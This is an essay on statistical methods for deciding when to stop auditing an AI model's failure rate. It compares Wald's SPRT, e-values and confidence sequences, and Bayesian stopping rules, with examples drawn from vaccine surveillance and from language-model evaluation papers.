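Vaccine safety monitoring is the closest parallel to an ongoing audit. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health insurers, analyses medical records after a vaccine comes into use. Its staff wanted to test the data every week. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an account of how they built the system, reports that they chose the SPRT because industry already used it for continuous monitoring and it appeared more sensitive than the alternatives. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reports that the Datalink has run this kind of surveillance since 2005. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly MaxSPRT tests that compare illness after vaccination with background rates.

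*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* summarises a test by Brown and colleagues, who ran MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million insured people. The method raised a signal for four of five drugs with known risks, a group that included the painkiller rofecoxib, and none for two antihistamines used as negative controls. This is encouraging, although two controls are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. Auditors could run the same exercise by replaying the records of models whose faults came to light later.

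In an early trial run of the Datalink, the older whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough appeared to cause fewer seizures than its newer replacement, contrary to the evidence from before licensing. Staff checked the raw data from each site and found strong trends over time in recorded seizures, probably because the sites had become better at collecting data. A sequential test can't distinguish an increase in harm from more complete recording. An audit could go wrong in the same way if its grader became stricter halfway through.

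*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* also points out that most of these methods assume that data already tested will not change, but health records arrive late and get corrected. Similarly, a reviewer in an audit may overturn old marks. One overturned failure divides Λ by about 3, which can bring it back below the boundary after the auditor has already halted the model.

### The test on language models and agents

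Recent uses of the SPRT on language models show large savings in trials, but few test whether the error rates hold. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) uses the test to check whether AI agents have got worse after a change to their prompts, tools or underlying model. Across four models and three kinds of task, the SPRT stopped after 22 trials on average, compared with a fixed sample of 100. Bhardwaj presents this as a 78% saving with the same error guarantees.

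However, every agent passed every trial. The rule approves an agent after 22 straight passes, so every test ended at 22 trials and the reported spread around the average is zero. By Bhardwaj's formulas, a test of a 90% pass rate against 80% would take about 54 trials on average for an agent that passes exactly 90% of the time. Because no agent's pass rate fell, the experiment cannot show how often the test would miss a real decline.

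A common way to improve a model's answers is to ask it the same question 40 times and take the most frequent answer. Lee and colleagues use the SPRT to stop sooner, once the leading answer is clearly ahead of the runner-up or a clear leader looks unlikely. This cut token use by 64% to 89% with similar accuracy. To achieve this, they set β close to 1 − α, which brings both of Wald's boundaries close to 1, so very little evidence is enough to stop. That is reasonable when a wrong stop means one wrong exam answer at most, but an auditor who copied the setting would have almost no protection against false approvals.

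*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) is a more useful guide to auditing because it measures false alarms directly. It studies gateways, which pass users' requests to a language model and might secretly substitute a different one. The experiment ran 2,000 streams of up to 200 responses each, with a 5% limit on false alarms. On honest streams, the SPRT raised a false alarm 2.35% of the time, and a test based on e-values did so 0.45% of the time. When the gateway sent 30% of requests to a different-sized model from the same family, the e-value test detected the substitution in over 99% of streams, after about 28 observations on average. When only the model's temperature differed, a setting that controls how random its answers are, the e-value test detected the change within 200 observations in fewer than 1% of streams.

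## The case for stopping at any time: e-values and confidence sequences

Wald's theory assumes that the auditor will keep testing until the likelihood ratio crosses a boundary. Real audits often stop or continue for other reasons. The budget runs out, the developer moves up the release date, or a manager reads a bad week of results and asks for another thousand items. Nobody writes down rules for these decisions, so their error rates can't be calculated. Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk, Peter Grünwald, Aaditya Ramdas and other statisticians conclude that an error guarantee should hold for every stopping rule, including rules that nobody could have stated in advance.

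Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that statisticians have condemned peeking since the 1940s with little effect. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. They also discuss a well-known study on confident body postures, whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion. Her team ran about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checked the effect each time. She recalled that this "seemed like saving money", which is also a motive for auditors who pay for every model call.

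Ramdas and colleagues would rather give researchers methods that allow peeking. They also think most research doesn't follow a stopping rule fixed in advance, since people deliberate after each batch of data and sometimes change the experiment. George Barnard made a similar point in his 1947 review of Wald's book.

### Betting against the null

The methods start from a game in which an auditor who wants to halt a model bets play money against the null hypothesis that its failure rate is at most 1%. She starts with one unit. Before each item, she chooses two nonnegative multipliers for her money, one for if the model fails the item and one for if it passes. The expected multiplier must be at most 1 whenever the null is true. She stakes all her money on every item, so her wealth after n items is the product of the n multipliers that applied.

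In the running example, she can use the same multipliers as the SPRT, 3 for a failure and about 0.98 for a pass. If the model fails exactly 1% of items, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 1, so the bet is fair. She cannot expect to make money if the null is true. If she becomes rich anyway, either she was very lucky or the null is false.

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. Each multiplier is an e-value, and so is her wealth after any fixed number of items. Her running wealth is a test supermartingale, meaning that it starts at 1, never becomes negative, and, under the null, is not expected to rise at the next step, given the record so far.

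Her wealth therefore equals the SPRT's likelihood ratio, Λ. Every fair bet against a single distribution is a likelihood ratio. Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x under the null and E(x) the multiplier for that outcome. If the bet is fair, the products E(x) × p(x) add up to 1 over all outcomes, so they form a probability distribution, q. Then E(x) = q(x)/p(x), and the auditor has in effect bet on q.

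The null covers every failure rate up to 1%, and this bet is valid for all of them. As with the SPRT, the average multiplier is below 1 when the true rate is below 1%, so her wealth shrinks on average.

Some null hypotheses are too broad to test with a single bet. One example is the hypothesis that the order of the items doesn't matter. According to Ramdas and colleagues, a bet that is valid under every distribution in that null can never gain money. They instead imagine a separate gambler for each distribution, all betting on the same items, and report the wealth of the poorest. The result is an e-process, a running statistic that is an e-value at every stopping time. The auditor of pass-or-fail items doesn't need this construction, because every test supermartingale is already an e-process.

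### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20.

To prove this, suppose the auditor stops betting as soon as her wealth reaches 20, or at item n if it hasn't reached 20 by then. None of her bets has a positive expected profit, so her expected wealth when she stops is at most 1. Her wealth is at least 20 if she reached the threshold and at least 0 if she didn't, so her expected wealth is also at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20 by item n. That probability is therefore at most 1/20. Since this bound holds for every n, it also holds for an audit that never ends.

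The guarantee holds whatever actually made her stop, because her wealth can be at 20 when she stops only if it reached 20 at some point, and the inequality already limits the probability of that. She can therefore check the record after every item, abandon the audit when the budget runs out, or resume it three months later.

The guarantee is slightly stricter than it needs to be. The probability of ever halting a model with a 1% failure rate is only about 3.5%, because of the same overshoot as in the SPRT. Ramdas and colleagues identify this overshoot as the main source of slack but still call the inequality "quite tight" in practice.

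Wealth can fall after reaching 20. Suppose the auditor halts the model, lets the remaining items in the batch finish, and finds her wealth down to 8. The 5% guarantee still holds for the halt, because Ville's inequality covers the highest wealth so far. One divided by that maximum is an anytime-valid p-value, which she can check as often as she likes. But her current wealth of 8 is a better summary of the current evidence.

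### Halting and approving by bets

The auditor in the running example can halt the model once her wealth reaches 20. Three failures in the first 17 items are enough, as are four in the first 72 or five in the first 127. If the model's true failure rate is 3%, she needs about 260 items on average. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of bet in their adaptive audits and sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 observations.

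Approval requires a second bet, against the null that the failure rate is at least 3%. Passes now earn money and failures lose it, and the auditor can choose how boldly to bet:

| Bet against "at least 3%" | A pass multiplies wealth by | A failure multiplies wealth by | Clean items needed | Extra passes needed per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a rate of 1% | 1.021 | 1/3 | 147 | about 54 |
| On a rate of 0.5% | 1.026 | 1/6 | 118 | about 70 |
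| Everything on passes | 1.031 | 0 | 99 | no recovery |

The bottom row is the familiar zero-failure rule, which approves a model after a set number of items without a failure. If the model has a clean record, this rule reaches a verdict sooner than any other bet in the table. But one failure takes all the auditor's money, and she can't win it back with later passes. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 37% chance of passing 99 items in a row, so the rule would not approve most such models. Ramdas and colleagues call risking everything like this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

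The cautious bet in the top row approves a model with a 1% failure rate after about 326 items on average. Its multipliers are the exact inverses of the halting multipliers, so the auditor can run both bets by tracking Λ alone. She halts when Λ reaches 20 and approves when it falls to 1/20, nearly the same boundaries as in the SPRT. Unlike in the SPRT, she may also stop testing between these boundaries, for any reason, and continue later.

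### How to choose the bet

A valid bet keeps the error rate below its cap, but it may still be useless. For example, if an auditor never stakes anything, her e-value stays at 1 and she never gathers evidence against the null hypothesis. She therefore also needs a way to choose among valid bets.

Maximising expected wealth is a poor way to choose a bet. Suppose a model fails 3% of items, and the auditor bets on a rate of 10% against the null rate of 1%. A failure then multiplies her wealth by 10 and a pass by about 0.91. Her expected wealth grows by 18% with every item, but only because a few extremely lucky records raise the average. Over a typical long record her wealth falls by about 2% an item, so she is almost certain to end up with very little.

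The usual goal is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, an idea that J. L. Kelly popularised in 1956. Wealth is a product of multipliers, so its logarithm is a sum, which settles close to its expected value over many items. When the alternative is a single distribution, the likelihood ratio maximises this growth rate, so the best bet against a model with a 3% failure rate is on 3%. Ramdas and colleagues show that betting on 3% also gives the best worst-case growth when the auditor wants to catch any rate from 3% upwards.

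An auditor who has no particular failure rate in mind can use the plug-in method, betting on each item with a rate estimated only from earlier items. She can start as if she had already seen 3 failures in 100 items, so her first bet is on a 3% rate. She shouldn't use the raw share of failures, because it is zero until the first failure, and a bet on zero loses everything when that failure comes. If the model fails 5 of its first 50 items, she bets on 8/150, or 5.3%, and another failure multiplies her wealth by 5.3. Whenever the estimate drops below 1%, she stakes nothing on the next item, which keeps the bet valid for every rate in the null.

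The mixture method instead splits the initial stake among several alternatives, as in the mixture SPRT. Each part grows or shrinks separately, and the total remains a valid wealth because a weighted average of e-values is an e-value. The weights are the shares of the stake placed on each alternative. They look like a Bayesian prior, but they needn't reflect the auditor's beliefs.

### Combining several audits

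Suppose one team audits a model in spring and has a wealth of 4 when its funding runs out. Another team audits the same model in autumn with new items and ends with 6. Neither result reaches 20, the threshold for halting the model at the 5% level, but their product is 24, which is enough.

Multiplication is valid here because, under the null, the autumn bets are fair or unfavourable whatever happened in spring. It remains valid even if the second team started its audit because the first result looked promising. If instead two graders mark the same 200 items, their results depend on each other, and the product could greatly overstate the evidence. The auditor can still average the two e-values, which requires no assumption about how they are related, but the average here is only 5. The average is valid only if she chooses the weights before seeing the results, so she cannot pick the higher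 e-value afterwards.

An auditor can also extend an audit after a near miss, which the five-look plan did not allow once it was finished. With the halting bet, nine failures in 520 items leave her with a wealth of 0.58, and she can keep testing from there for as long as she likes.

Every time she discards a disappointing result like this one and starts again with a full unit, she adds to the risk of a false halt, as a new error budget each year does. To be able to restart, she has to set aside part of her original stake for it in advance.

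### Intervals that hold at all times

Auditors usually want to report a failure rate as well as a verdict. A 95% confidence interval contains the true rate with 95% probability if the auditor fixed the number of items in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each item, and there is a 95% probability that every interval in the series contains the true rate. The current interval is therefore valid whenever the auditor stops, without the corrections that a group sequential design requires. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins developed the idea in the 1960s, but few statisticians worked on it until about 2017.

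Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a simple construction that spreads the permitted error over all possible sample sizes. Let δ be the total error, say 5%. The interval after n items gets a share δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to exactly δ. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1, then gives the half-width of each interval:

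bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)).

At 500 items, the confidence sequence has a half-width of about 13 percentage points. A fixed-time Hoeffding interval has a half-width of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or about 6 points. Neither is narrow enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one. Even if the model never failed, the upper end of the fixed-time interval would drop below 3% only with a planned sample of about 2,050 items, and the upper end of the confidence sequence only after about 12,800.

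The problem comes mostly from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable scores possible. Pass-or-fail scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 when the failure rate is 50%, but only about 0.1 when it is 1%. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) construct intervals that are narrower when the variance is low, without having to know the variance beforehand.

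In this method, the auditor plays a separate game against every candidate rate m. An item with score x multiplies her wealth in that game by 1 + λ(x − m), where λ is her bet, positive if she is betting that the true rate is above m and negative if below. She sets λ from earlier items and bets more when the scores have varied little. The interval contains every rate m for which her wealth is still below 20. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, so by Ville's inequality there is at most a 5% chance that she ever excludes it.

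The auditor doesn't know whether the true rate is above or below m, so she puts half her money on each side. To exclude a candidate on its own, one half must grow to 40 times its starting value. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also cap each bet at one half or three quarters of the stake that would risk ruin. With the three-quarters cap, 161 clean items bring the upper end of the interval below 3%. This is only 14 more than she needed when she bet on a rate of 1%, and she didn't have to name a rate in advance.

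The score x can be any number between 0 and 1, so severity ratings from 0 to 10 can be divided by 10. The auditor then tests average severity. She doesn't have to specify how often a tolerable model would get each score, which an SPRT would require. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, betting intervals were about as wide as the alternatives on coin-flip data and much narrower on lopsided scores with little variance. Severity scores in a safety audit will probably look more like the lopsided scores.

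For pass-or-fail items, the auditor can also build a confidence sequence from a mixture. She spreads her money over all failure rates from 0% to 100%, using a standard set of weights called the Jeffreys prior, and keeps every rate against which this mixed bet has not reached 20. Suppose the model fails 5 of its first 500 items. The 95% intervals are then as follows:

| Interval | Valid at | Lower end | Upper end |
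|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 500 items only | 0% | 7.1% |
| Hoeffding sequence | any time | 0% | 13.9% |
| Exact binomial | 500 items only | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Mixture sequence | any time | 0.1% | 3.5% |

The mixture sequence is far better than either Hoeffding interval, but unlike the exact interval for a planned 500 items, it doesn't rule out a rate of 3%.

### What the freedom costs

Critics are right that an auditor who wants to be able to stop at any time needs more items to reach the same conclusion. The increase has two separate causes, though, and she can avoid many of the extra items due to the first.

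One drawback is that evidence builds more slowly when the auditor doesn't know the alternative. With 5 failures in 500 items, a bet on a 1% failure rate against 3% leaves her with a wealth of 100, so she approves the model. The broad mixture leaves her with only 3.6. After n items, a mixture of this kind divides the wealth by roughly the square root of n, which is about 22 for 500 items, and the actual factor here is 28. If the true rate is 1%, she would need about 360 more items to make up the difference.

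Most of this loss comes from the 89% of her money that she bet on failure rates above 3%, because those bets could never help to show that the rate is lower. If she spreads all her money over rates below 3%, with the same relative weights, her wealth is 32 and she approves the model after all.

Unlimited looks also make the test less powerful at a given sample size, even if the auditor names the right alternative. If the failure rate is 3% and she bets on 3%, she will have halted the model by item 521 about 90% of the time, compared with just over 95% for a single look at 521 items. To get back to 95%, she would have to allow up to about 700 items. The single look does better because it uses all its permitted error at item 521, whereas Ville's inequality also covers every earlier and later item. But she can usually stop long before the limit when betting, since the bet reaches 20 after about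 260 items on average.

The trial simulations by Sokolova and Sokolov also support this. Their e-value test came closer to the group sequential test with twenty looks than with five, as expected if part of the gap comes from allowing for looks that nobody takes. An auditor with a firm schedule and a known end date should therefore prefer a group sequential plan. The e-value test is worth the extra items when the audit is open-ended or when someone outside the audit team can end it.

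Some recent papers report that these methods need fewer samples, not more, but the size of the reduction depends on the method they are compared with. Asiaee tests whether a simplified version of a neural network gives the same output as the original when a researcher alters both networks' internal states in matching ways. Each comparison either passes or fails. One simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time. A betting sequence certified at least 90% agreement after 64 comparisons, while the Hoeffding sequence needed 1,141. Certifying 95% agreement took 252 and 6,888 comparisons, respectively. Across these experiments, the betting sequence needed 10 to 30 times fewer comparisons.

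Much of that saving arises because Hoeffding's inequality performs poorly on rare failures. An auditor who had chosen the zero-failure rule beforehand would need 29 clean comparisons to show a disagreement rate below 10%. Asiaee limits the bet to one half, so at a candidate disagreement rate of 10%, each agreement multiplies the wealth by at most 1.05. Reaching a wealth of 20 therefore takes at least 62 comparisons, and the experiment took 64. With the same limit, an audit would need at least 202 clean comparisons to show a disagreement rate below 3%.

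Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, try to reduce the number of benchmark questions needed to evaluate a new model. They use earlier models' records to predict how likely the new one is to answer each question correctly. The evaluator favours questions that should shrink the confidence sequence fastest, and stops once it is narrow enough. Hsu and Shekhar compare two kinds of bet. The first uses the likelihood ratio between the predicted pattern of correct answers and the closest pattern that fits the candidate accuracy. It grows fastest if the predictions are right. The second uses an estimate of the model's overall accuracy, corrected for how often the evaluator picks each question. It is less affected by poor predictions, but it must be smaller if the evaluator rarely picks some questions.

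Hsu and Shekhar ran both on simulated models and 500 questions, with several rules for picking the next question. No rule was best in every case, and picking questions uniformly at random was often competitive, especially with the second bet. They call the paper preliminary and warn that the algorithm they ran, which checks only a grid of candidate accuracies, does not in general keep the 95% guarantee.

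One of their simulated models got about 1.4% of questions wrong on average, close to the rates in the running example. For that model, too, picking questions at random did surprisingly well, even when the evaluator knew the true chance of a correct answer on every question. But the narrowest interval they aimed for was 5 percentage points wide, more than twice the gap between 1% and 3%. An auditor who needs to separate those two rates would have to continue well past where these experiments stopped.

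## The case for stopping on beliefs and losses: the Bayesian view

An auditor who uses e-values can stop at any time, but in exchange she has to test more items. Many Bayesian statisticians think this extra testing is unnecessary. They treat probability as a degree of belief, and they hold that her beliefs about a model should depend on its results, not on why she stopped collecting them.

The auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. After each item, she multiplies the weight on each rate by the probability of the observed result at that rate, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. She stops when the posterior makes one verdict probable enough, given how serious a mistake would be.

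### Why the stopping rule drops out

Suppose two auditors see the same model fail 2 items out of 200, with the second failure on the last item. To approve the model, each must reject the hypothesis that its failure rate is at least 3%. The first auditor had planned to run exactly 200 items, so her p-value is the chance of two or fewer failures in 200 items at a 3% failure rate. That is 5.9%, so she can't approve the model. The second had planned to stop at the second failure, so her p-value is the chance of needing at least 200 items to reach it at the same rate. That is 1.7%, so she approves the model.

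For a Bayesian, the two records carry the same evidence. At a failure rate p, the probability of two failures in 200 items is 19,900 × p²(1 − p)¹⁹⁸ under the first plan, and the probability of stopping at item 200 is 199 × p²(1 − p)¹⁹⁸ under the second. The constants count the possible positions of the failures and don't depend on p, so they cancel when each auditor rescales her weights. If both auditors start with equal weight on all rates from 0% to 100%, both become 94.2% sure that the rate is below 3%.

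According to the likelihood principle, all of a record's evidence about p is contained in how the probability of that record varies with p. *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (Edwards, Lindman and Savage, 1963) concluded that researchers may collect data until they have proved their point or run out of "time, money, or patience". Pilditch cites Berger and Wolpert's 1988 book on the principle as a key reason for using Bayesian methods to decide when to stop an evaluation.

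The Bayesian argument requires that the decision to stop depend only on the recorded results or on things unrelated to the failure rate, such as the budget. If a developer ends an audit because its own staff have just seen the model fail elsewhere, the stop is itself evidence that the auditor's posterior does not include.

*The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) records a discussion among Savage, Peter Armitage and others. Armitage, who later helped calculate the error rates of repeated looks, agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against Bayesian methods. He worried about investigators who deliberately stop once the results have moved far enough. Bayesians often reply that an experimenter's private intentions cannot change what the data mean. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a post on a blog that defends error rates, rejects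 this "argument from intentions". A stopping rule affects how often a procedure gives a wrong answer, which is a fact about the procedure even if only the auditor knows the rule.

### How the prior changes the number of items

In the running example, suppose the auditor starts with a uniform prior, which gives every failure rate equal weight. After n items without a failure, her posterior probability that the rate is below 3% is 1 − 0.97^(n+1). This probability passes 95% at 98 items.

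Other priors change that number considerably. The beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is a convenient family of priors, with a density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). Each failure adds 1 to a, and each pass adds 1 to b. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so using another prior in the family is like adding imaginary earlier results to the uniform one. The optimistic prior below is equivalent to adding 48 passes, and the sceptical one to adding 17 passes and one failure.

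| Prior | Average failure rate before testing | Items needed with no failures | Items needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 49) | 2% | 50 | 108 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 98 | 156 |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 138 | 189 |

The uniform prior needs fewer clean items than the sceptical one, even though its average failure rate is much higher. This is because a run of passes quickly rules out high failure rates, and after that the result depends mostly on how much weight the prior puts close to zero, where the sceptical prior puts very little. By contrast, an auditor who starts with Beta(1, 99), which has an average rate of 1%, is already 95% sure that the rate is below 3% and would approve the model without testing anything.

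### Stopping as a decision

A fixed threshold such as 95% ignores the cost of testing and how bad each mistake would be. In Bayesian decision theory, the auditor assigns a loss to each error and a cost to each test item. She continues as long as she expects further testing to reduce her losses by more than it costs.

Suppose testing an item carries a loss of 1 unit, a false halt 1,000 and a false approval 2,000. The model's failure rate is either 1% or 3%, which the auditor considers equally likely, and she can run up to two batches of 100 items.

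She solves the problem by backward induction, starting from the end. There is no more testing after the second batch, so for each possible record she works out which verdict has the lower expected loss. With these losses, she should halt if the probability that the rate is 3% exceeds one third. She then moves back to the end of the first batch and, for each number of failures, compares the expected loss of the better verdict now with the expected loss of continuing. The expected loss of continuing is 100 units for the items plus the average loss from the best verdict after the second batch, weighted by the probability of each result of that batch.

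| Failures in first 100 items | Probability that the rate is 3% | Better verdict now, and its expected loss | Expected loss if she continues | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | Approve, 230 | 265 | Approve |
| 1 | 28% | Approve, 569 | 396 | Continue |
| 2 | 55% | Halt, 451 | 433 | Continue |
| 3 | 79% | Halt, 211 | 309 | Halt |

With four or more failures, she should also halt. Finally, she works back to the start, where halting the model without any test has an expected loss of 500. Running the first batch and then following the table has an expected loss of 378, including the cost of the items, so the audit is worth starting.

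The decision to stop should account for the value of testing many more items, not just the next one. After two failures in 100 items, the better verdict is to halt, and one more item can't change that whether the model passes or fails it, so that item has no value on its own. But 100 more items would often change the verdict, and they lower the expected loss by 118 at a cost of 100.

If the auditor can test without limit and considers only two possible failure rates, the best rule is a sequential probability ratio test. Its boundaries come from the prior and the losses instead of from chosen error rates.

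### Does optional stopping harm a Bayesian?

Psychologists and statisticians have argued for years about whether optional stopping harms Bayesian inference, partly because they use different tests of harm. The argument mostly concerns the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood ratio, except that if a hypothesis covers many failure rates, the analyst averages the likelihood over them, weighted by the prior. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) separates three questions: whether the calculation depends on the stopping rule, whether the posterior odds match the true frequencies, and whether the procedure limits false rejections.

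Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, used simulation to test whether posterior odds match true frequencies. He generated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations. Among the experiments with posterior odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Next he let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. This changed the distribution of the odds considerably, but odds of any given size still closely matched the true ratio. They also matched when he stopped at p < 0.05, a rule that raised the false-positive rate of the ordinary test to 11.5%.

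Rouder's targets included Sanborn and Hills, who argue in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* that the choice of stopping rule can greatly increase an experimenter's chance of finding the evidence she wants. Rouder doesn't deny this. In one of his own simulations, both hypotheses were false, and an experimenter who stopped on reaching 10 to 1 for her favoured hypothesis was twice as likely to reach that threshold as to reach 10 to 1 against it. He thinks posterior odds between two badly wrong models are meaningless under any stopping rule.

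De Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, object that the simulations draw the true effects from the same prior that the analyst uses. The odds are then right on average over the prior but may be wrong at a particular true value. Most analysts use default priors, chosen for convenience, and would not bet on them. De Heide and Grünwald propose the stronger requirement that the odds be right at each fixed value. Under optional stopping, they find that this holds only for a special kind of prior on nuisance parameters, which are quantities, such as the variance, that the analyst needs but isn't testing. They conclude that only someone whose prior represents her actual beliefs, at least fairly well, can say that optional stopping is no problem.

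In the running example, suppose the auditor has a uniform prior and approves the model as soon as she is 95% sure that its failure rate is below 3%, but the true rate is exactly 3%. If she looks only once, after 98 items, she wrongly approves the model 5% of the time. If she checks after every item, she can also approve at item 156 with one failure, at item 207 with two, or at item 256 with three. By then the probability of a false approval is 11%, and it approaches 100% as she keeps testing.

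By her own beliefs, an auditor who keeps testing until she is 95% sure that the rate is below 3% is very unlikely to get there, even though she seems to be sampling to a foregone conclusion. Before testing, she expects her posterior probability for any claim to equal, on average, her prior probability. Her prior probability that the rate is below 3% is 3%, so the chance she gives herself of ever reaching 95% is at most 3/95, or about 3.2%. Her uniform prior gives no weight to a rate of exactly 3%, so she sees no danger in that case. A regulator might see one if she suspects that the developer trained the model until it only just passed. The two would then disagree about the risk of continuing until the result looks good, even though they agree on how to read each item.

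Even this assurance requires a prior whose total weight is finite. Some default priors are improper, meaning that their weights add up to infinity. With normally distributed data and a flat prior over every possible mean, the 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, is the same as the ordinary confidence interval. An analyst who keeps collecting data and checking the interval is certain to see it exclude zero eventually, even if the true mean is zero.

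A default prior can also make the result depend on the stopping rule. For pass-or-fail items, Harold Jeffreys's standard recipe weights each failure rate p in proportion to p^(−1/2)(1 − p)^(−1/2) if the auditor fixes the number of items, but p^(−1)(1 − p)^(−1/2) if she tests until a fixed number of failures. Two auditors who follow the recipe may then disagree about the same record because they planned to stop at different points, which violates the likelihood principle.

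### Where the two camps agree

A Bayes factor against a single failure rate is the wealth from a mixture of bets weighted by the prior, so it is also an e-process. If an auditor tests a rate of exactly 1% and halts when the Bayes factor reaches 20, the probability of a false halt is at most 5% under any stopping rule, by Ville's inequality. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) therefore argues that even an analyst who cares only about error rates can report the Bayes factor and ignore how data collection ended.

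A posterior threshold has no such cap. An auditor who starts with 10 to 1 odds that a model is unacceptable needs a Bayes factor of only 1.9 to become 95% sure. The same inequality then guarantees only that she will halt a model with a 1% failure rate at most 53% of the time.

The 5% cap also disappears if the auditor averages over the failure rates in the null hypothesis. After 98 clean items, the uniform prior gives a Bayes factor of about 627 for "below 3%" against "3% or more". The factor is this large because the second hypothesis includes rates such as 40% and 70%, which make 98 passes in a row practically impossible and so lower its average likelihood. Against a rate of exactly 3%, the Bayes factor is only 6.3, and it takes 148 clean items to reach 20. An auditor who approves when this factor reaches 20 keeps the 5% cap for every failure rate from 3% upwards, so she should report the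 Bayes factor against exactly 3%.

### A Bayesian stopping rule for language-model tests

Pilditch built a Bayesian stopping rule into an open-source tool called optstop, which is designed to measure performance precisely rather than to choose between two hypotheses. By default, testing of a model on a task ends once the 97% credible interval for its average score is less than 5 percentage points wide. A fallback rule ends testing if the interval has stopped shrinking noticeably. Evaluators often repeat a prompt several times, so the tool applies the same checks to individual items. A hierarchical model combines the items by treating their success rates as draws from a common population, so the estimate for an item with few results also uses results from the others.

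The main experiment covered three kinds of score, each at low, medium and high performance. For right-or-wrong scores, Pilditch used mathematics problems from MATH with GPT-3.5 Turbo, science questions from GPQA Diamond with GPT-4o, and general-knowledge questions from MMLU with GPT-4o. The other six settings used WritingBench, which is scored from 0 to 10, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. He varied Claude's performance by limiting answers to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens. Each setting had about 200 items with ten repetitions. The tool ran every trial and recorded where it would have stopped, so he could compare the shortened run with the full one.

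Early stopping would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, averaging 81%, and between 59% and 84% for right-or-wrong scores. Average scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 points at most. That is a good result for a benchmark, but in the running example 2 points is the whole gap between a tolerated and an unacceptable model. When Pilditch tested whether the scores agreed to within 2 points, the results were inconclusive for two of the three right-or-wrong settings, although pooling all nine settings clearly showed that early stopping made almost no difference.

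The default width is also too loose for such an audit. With a uniform prior in place of Pilditch's hierarchical model, an auditor would stop after 68 clean items, when the interval still runs from 0% to almost 5%. Pilditch adds a safeguard for rare events. When the estimated score is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which would extend the same audit to 348 clean items. In a simulation with a success rate of about 1%, the tool without this safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, although the rate in the full data was 0.65%. With the safeguard, it ran 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

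The safeguard is designed to catch rare successes at dangerous tasks, and it has no effect on scores near 100%. If an auditor scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, a model that fails 1% of items scores 99%, so the tool stops early. She should score failures as 1 instead, and should probably raise the 1% threshold too, since a model that fails 2% of items would not trigger the safeguard.

The method assumes that the items within a group are interchangeable and come in random order. The evaluation software that runs the tool can shuffle them but doesn't by default. Pilditch warns that the stopping decisions may be invalid if items are chosen adaptively or the model drifts during the test. Both are likely in an audit that lasts for months. He also reports that in simulations with a fixed number of items, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.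 A narrow interval can therefore miss the true rate, and an auditor who wants a stated error rate will have to run simulations to check how often her rule goes wrong.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

The tool lets its user choose the prior, for example by centring it on a model's earlier results. Pilditch notes that a well-chosen centre can lead to earlier stopping, and he estimates that 10 to 20 items would correct a bad choice when performance is middling. Correcting a prior takes many more items when failures are rare. In the table of priors above, the sceptical prior requires 88 more clean items than the optimistic one, and a developer can always propose a prior under which the model passes at once.

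One remedy is to publish the Bayes factor and let each party apply its own prior odds. Rouder gives the example of someone who claims to make coins land tails by asking them, and who gets 527 tails from 1,000 flips. The Bayes factor is 4.3 in favour of a small effect. Two people can agree on how far the data should move them and still disagree about the claim. A person who started at even odds now believes it at 4.3 to 1, while a sceptic who started at a million to one against is still at about 235,000 to one against.

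This works when each hypothesis names a single rate. If a hypothesis covers a range, the Bayes factor depends on how the rates within it are weighted, which the two sides can also dispute. Somebody still has to make one decision about the model, and that decision depends heavily on the prior odds. The SPRT in the running example wrongly halts 3.5% of models with a 1% failure rate and correctly halts 95% of those with a 3% rate. If half of all models are unacceptable, fewer than 4% of its halts are false, but if only one in a hundred models is unacceptable, nearly four in five halts are false.

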